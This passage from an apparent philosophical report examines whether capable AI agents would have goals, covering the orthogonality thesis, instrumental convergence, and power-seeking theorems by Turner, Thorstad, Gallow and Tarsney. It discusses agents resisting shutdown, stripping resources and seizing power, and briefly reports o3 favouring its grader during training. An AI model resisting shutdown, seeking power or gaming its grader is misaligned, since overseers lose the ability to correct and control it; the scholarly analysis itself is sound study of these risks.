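Suppose this machine learns that a dam will burst and drown a village, and that it could prevent this by opening a sluice. On Swinburne's premises, once it believes that opening the sluice is best, it desires to do so. It has no non-rational desires to compete with this one, so it opens the sluice. It has acquired a goal just by learning something. The argument therefore suits this machine better than it suits a paperclip maximiser. But Swinburne is describing a person, who already forms purposes based on beliefs. If the machine couldn't form purposes, he would have to show that knowledge could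 give it that ability.

On a Humean view, the machine would leave the sluice shut however much it learned about the flood, unless it got a desire from some other source. Müller and Cannon mention this sort of case, an AI with moral insight and no motivation at all. They ask whether such a machine is possible and whether it would threaten humanity, and leave both questions open. A Humean can answer that it is possible, and that it wouldn't try to harm the villagers but wouldn't save them either.

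If the only objective reasons are justifying ones, the machine could rationally open the sluice or do nothing. Wilson would still expect it to open the sluice, since it has nothing to weigh against the villagers' lives. But that conclusion depends on the Humean being wrong about motivation.

Petersen's method does not apply to this machine, which has no goals to reconcile or make precise. It could find out what its makers hoped it would do, but it would need a reason to adopt their hopes.

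### What survives of the orthogonality thesis

Taken literally, the claim that every level of intelligence can go with every goal is false. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives the example of a goal so complicated that describing it would take five planets' worth of material. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this about some goal has to say that no society could build an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years and every incentive to try, or pursue the goal efficiently itself. This is hard to believe, since people have pursued dreadful goals with great skill.

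Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, where people can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward they specify. Programs that play video games sometimes learn to do something pointless, such as going round in circles indefinitely to collect points. He leaves open whether training on such varied rewards could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. Armstrong's narrower claim probably holds if intelligence means skill at finding means to ends. But if intelligence includes fully understanding what there is reason to do, the claim fails on Swinburne's premises, at least for an agent without non-rational desires.

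Even if every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible, it doesn't follow that all pairings are equally likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim about what is possible and then relying on a stronger one to argue that AI will probably be hostile. The pairings can't all be equally likely, because there are infinitely many possible goals, such as making one paperclip, two, three, and so on. If each goal had the same probability above zero, the probabilities would add up to more than 1, and if each had a probability of zero, they would add up to 0. Bostrom himself thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human values.

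Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to solve other problems may depend on each other. If so, decent goals could be common, though not inevitable, among intelligent machines. Dung replies that this would show only that such machines are good at moral reasoning, not that they want to act on it.

Häggström describes another way goals could be unevenly distributed. If a machine revises its goal over time, we can picture the goal moving through a space of possible goals. Under the orthogonality thesis it could settle almost anywhere, and under the Tall Order only on what is objectively right. But there might be a moderate number of places where it could settle, or none, in which case it would keep changing.

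Bostrom's thesis doesn't cover an agent with no goal, and Armstrong assumes that his agents have goals. But one of Armstrong's arguments extends to agents without them. He points out that AIXI, the idealised learner, works with any reward signal. If the signal is always 0, AIXI has no reason to prefer any outcome, even its own survival, because death also counts as 0. Its methods of prediction and planning are unchanged.

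This agent can still count as intelligent under a well-known definition that Müller and Cannon quote, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It achieves no goals, but someone can have an ability without using it, as a chess master does after giving up the game. If we replaced the signal with one that rewarded chess victories, the agent would start winning with the same planning methods.

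So a highly intelligent agent with no goal seems possible in Bostrom's sense of "intelligent". Such agents may already exist in a limited form. Dung mentions Patrick Butlin's argument that systems can't have goals if they are trained purely by supervised learning, which teaches them to reproduce the correct answers to examples. The argument wouldn't cover commercial language models, because they also go through reinforcement learning.

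## What changes when the agent is very capable but not perfect

The older arguments rely on a perfect being's self-sufficiency, complete knowledge, changelessness and unlimited power. A physical agent has none of these qualities in full, and this affects each argument differently. For example, engineers might build a machine that cares about nothing, but it would still need energy to run.

### Needing something and wanting it

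A machine uses energy to compute, has to shed the heat this produces, and has parts that wear out. It could depend less on people by putting up solar panels and making its own spare parts, but it would then depend on the sun and a supply of metal.

The argument from lack applies only to a being that lacks nothing, so it doesn't rule out wants in an imperfect machine, such as one with a failing battery. But lacking something doesn't show that the machine wants anything. A car with an empty tank needs petrol to run, but only the driver wants it to run. Something other than the lack has to make a machine care. If it ranks all outcomes equally, it has no more reason to recharge its battery than to let it go flat.

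Unlike Murphy's perfect being, a machine with goals that relies on people to run the power stations needs their cooperation. Followers of Hobbes would say that this dependence also gives it a reason to treat them well. That reason protects people only weakly, since it lasts only until the machine can run the power stations itself.

### Knowledge and change

A real machine would know even less than McCarthy's robots, which couldn't calculate the future in time to use the result. So even if Swinburne is right that knowing what is best makes an agent want to do it, a machine could do something terrible because it was mistaken, as a kind doctor may prescribe the wrong drug.

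An agent that lacks the knowledge it needs to achieve a goal has reason to pursue that knowledge too. For example, a machine looking for a cure has reason to run experiments, whereas an omniscient being has nothing to find out.

Ignorance also makes it easier to act without a goal. Unlike the omniscient creator that Kumarila questioned, a machine might keep composing tunes only because nothing stops it, without any part of the system checking whether they are worth composing.

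A machine computes by passing from one state to another, so it can't think without changing. Its ranking of outcomes could stay the same while everything else about it changed, although someone with access to its memory could change the ranking too. Plato's argument that a god could change only for the worse doesn't apply to the machine, since it isn't in the best possible condition and could improve.

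Unlike Plato's gods, the machine can also lose its contentment later, for instance if someone unplugs it. If it cares whether the contentment lasts, it has a reason to act now.

### Mill on why anyone uses means

The laws of nature and other agents limit what any machine can do. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people use means to reach their ends only because of limits like these. In *Theism*, an essay published in 1874, he considers the argument that living things are so well adapted that God must have designed them. He gives the argument some weight, but thinks every sign of design is "so much evidence against the Omnipotence of the Designer", as quoted in a review in The Spectator that October. Mill reasons that to design something is to adapt means to an end, and someone who could achieve the end just by willing it wouldn't need means. He gives the example of a man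 moving his arms, who doesn't use machinery to do it unless he is paralysed.

Mill argues that an all-powerful God would not need contrivances to make people recognise his work, because he could simply will them to know that he made them.

Mill goes too far if he means that an all-powerful being would never choose means. It might want the means as well as the end, just as a crime novelist could name the murderer on page one but wants her readers to work it out. Some ends also require certain conditions. Mawson's example of a valuable thing that God lacks was the courage of someone who overcomes temptation, which even unlimited power can't produce without a temptation.

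These exceptions don't extend to the means on Bostrom's list. More money, better computers and a longer life are useful because they make other things easier to get, and nothing is hard for an all-powerful being to get. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore presupposes an agent with limits. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous version of the argument. On a simple account, something promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. In this sense, nothing can promote the goal of a being that is already certain to achieve it.

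An all-powerful being could still have goals. If it wanted sick children to be well, they would be well, and it wouldn't have to build a hospital first.

### How much a limited agent should take

Whether an agent needs fewer resources as it gets closer to unlimited power depends on its goal. A toy model invented for this report can show this.

Suppose an agent wants one thing, such as a working vaccine. With skill *k* and an amount *r* of resources, it succeeds with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*kr*</sup>. More skill or more resources raise this probability, but each extra unit of resources raises it less than the one before. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and each unit of resources it uses subtracts *c* from that value, so it should choose *r* to maximize 1 − *e*<sup>−*kr*</sup> − *cr*.

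A little more *r* raises the probability of success at the rate *ke*<sup>−*kr*</sup> and raises the cost at the rate *c*. The agent should keep adding resources until these rates are equal, which happens at *r* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*. If *k* is no greater than *c*, even the first bit of resources costs more than it is worth, and the best amount is zero. With *c* = 0.01, the results are as follows:

| Skill *k* | Best amount of resources *r* | Probability of success |
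|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.027 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 90% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 99.99% |

A hopelessly unskilled agent doesn't try. A slightly better one takes a great deal, because it needs that much to have a decent chance of success. Beyond that point, more skilled agents take less, and the best amount to take approaches zero as *k* grows without limit, which is what Mill would expect.

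Now suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and the clips it makes from *r* units of resources are worth *kr* to it. Each unit adds *k* in value, and acquiring it subtracts *c*. Once *k* exceeds *c*, the agent should take everything available, and becoming more skilled only increases its gain from each unit.

The vaccine maker also becomes greedy if using more resources has no downside. With *k* = 1 and ten units already in use, an eleventh would raise its probability of success by only about 0.00003, but the agent should take the unit if doing so has no downside. Anything the agent minds counts as a downside, so taking a hospital's electricity has one if the agent minds leaving the hospital without power.

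An agent that doesn't care about the vaccine gets a payoff of 0 from success instead of 1. However skilled it is, it takes no resources if taking them lowers its payoff at all. If taking them doesn't affect its payoff, it has no reason to take them or to leave them.

### Turner's theorem and Dreamland

The model assumes a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something about most goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the policy that collects the most reward over time. They define its power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could collect from there on, across many possible ways of assigning rewards.

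For example, suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state gives the agent 1/2 on average, while the better of the room's two states gives it 2/3, so it has more power in the room.

Their main results don't need random rewards. Suppose we take any assignment of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way. Entering the room is best in at least as many of the shuffled versions as shutdown is, because the room offers a copy of what shutdown offers, staying in one state for ever, and something more. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later strengthened this kind of result. It showed that, in one of the original paper's small examples, avoiding shutdown gives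 the best average reward in at least three-quarters of the versions. The earlier proof had guaranteed only half.

In line with Mill's argument, Turner and colleagues also prove that an agent has the most power possible in a state from which it can reach any state in one step and then stay there. If every state is like this, no move gives the agent more power than any other, so it can't seek power.

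The theorem allows for an indifferent agent but implies nothing about how it will behave. If all the rewards are equal, shuffling them changes nothing and every policy is optimal. An agent with a goal can also be largely inactive without contradicting the theorem. If its only reward is in one state of the room, it will go to that state and stay there for ever. It has avoided shutdown, but it may look as idle as the woman in the armchair. So the theorem gives some reason to expect that a machine with a goal would resist being switched off, even if it is idle, but no reason to expect that it would be busy.

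In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorem shows much less about danger than people suppose. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem, most agents will tend to go there. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but then we are relying on what the agent cares about rather than on the number of states. If we accept the result instead, we can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

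This is a strong objection to counting states, because the same theorem that seemed to show that agents avoid inactivity can also show that they prefer something very close to it, depending on how finely we divide inactivity into states.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem leaves out the people who choose the rewards, and that shuffling values is a poor way to predict what a decent agent will do. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts rank something else above helping, but this gives us no reason to fear for her if the person is kind. Seeking power in Turner's sense also doesn't have to threaten anyone. For example, an agent that values the shutdown state above everything else has the most power, in this sense, when it shuts itself down.

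Another model that Thorstad discusses, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with indifference more directly. They divide the universe into regions and prove that an agent will strip the resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can use them to gain more elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since he doesn't care about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But he grinds them because he wants coffee. An agent that was indifferent to every region would gain nothing by stripping any of them. An agent that is indifferent to people therefore has a motive to harm them only if it wants something else.

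In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people move too quickly from the claim that power would help most agents achieve their goals to the claim that these agents would take so much power that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, agents might not pursue power even if it would help them, or they might pursue some without taking that much. Only a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe, and he thinks nobody has given a good argument that it is likely.

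Thorstad adds that the known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is reassuring about what the model understands, but giving the right answers doesn't guarantee acting on them, as with Dung's professor of ethics. And o3, a far more sophisticated system than the key collector, came to favour its grader's wishes during training, though nobody had asked it to. Wanting to please a grader is still a long way from wanting to rule the world, so Thorstad can fairly say the alarming claim needs more support.

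### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if we knew nothing about her desires. He thinks it is fair to wonder why she should have any, but he grants that she does and treats them as a random draw. He assumes that:

- we have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy her better than another;
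- she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount;
- learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

He also allows the agent to care how an outcome comes about. She might want to calculate the digits of pi but dislike stopping to seize more computers.

On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If her only options are to gather resources or do nothing, she is equally likely to choose either. With *n* options, she chooses any given one with probability at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so if doing nothing is one of four options, the probability that she chooses it is at least 1/8. Gallow's results therefore cover inaction, as an act that Sia might want to perform.

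He does find some biases. If the strengths of her desires for every world also follow the same normal distribution, Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, she also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires her to. She also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. She will probably wait, because only one plan takes the first prize and many begin by waiting.

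A bias towards more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than not. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

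His assumptions make a long period of inaction unlikely. Suppose Sia must choose ten times between acting and doing nothing, and knows what each series of choices will lead to. Only one of her 1,024 possible plans is to do nothing every time. If how much she likes each resulting world is an independent draw from the same distribution, the probability that she likes that plan best is 1 in 1,024.

But an agent's desires are rarely independent. Someone who enjoys one quiet afternoon will probably enjoy another, so a taste for rest could make a plan to rest every time much more likely than that. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow agreed that critics should focus on how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires, and asked which distribution they would use. The right one probably depends on how people train the machine.

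Gallow mentions that Sia could desire every world equally, but this has a probability of zero in his model because he draws her desires from a continuous range, where two draws almost never match exactly. His results describe what to expect from a machine with unknown desires, and don't bear on whether it will have any.

### Power by default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He too considers an agent with random goals, but he makes fewer assumptions about how likely each goal is. The agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. We have no reason in advance to think it favours one outcome over another, and we can't rule out any ranking except one that ranks all outcomes equally. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of gambles over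 the outcomes.

The agent is more likely to take one path over another if the first lets it bring about every gamble the second does, and others too. If the path widens the range of gambles in every direction, as having more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to take it, even at a small risk. Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying.

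Gallow would dispute that last step. He lets Sia care about more than the result, so she might prefer a world in which she is dead to a similar one in which she is alive and idle, and so surviving wouldn't give her everything that dying would. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could stop an agent from doing it. But he suspects that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

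Tarsney rules out indifference by assigning zero probability to rankings that rate all outcomes equally. He says that a system with such a ranking has "in effect, no final goals" and doesn't seem to be a genuine agent. The assumption is reasonable in a paper about how agents pursue their goals, but it means his results can't show that a capable machine will have goals.

He doesn't rule out agents that want to rest. If such an agent could be certain of resting forever, more power would be no use to it. A physical agent can't be certain of that, so it is more like the vaccine maker, which could always use a little more power if resources were free.

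Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can compare every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose a restaurant serves three dishes and picks the diner's meal by lottery. The diner may either strike one dish off, leaving an even chance of each of the others, or pick a favourite, which gives her a 3/5 chance of that dish and a 1/5 chance of each of the others. If she hates one dish and likes the other two equally, she should strike off the one she hates, because she is then certain to get a dish she likes. If she likes only one dish, she should pick it as her favourite, because 3/5 is better than 1/2. We can't say which offer gives her more power without knowing something about her tastes.

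The difficulty matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than that, whatever it wants. Tarsney calls absolute power an idealisation, and arguably an impossible one, but he argues that coming very close to it would be nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of coming that close might therefore take large risks. But in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life, he thinks we may be able to infer little about what agents will do from the fact that power is useful.

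An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by asking. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting anchovies only if the others couldn't stop her.
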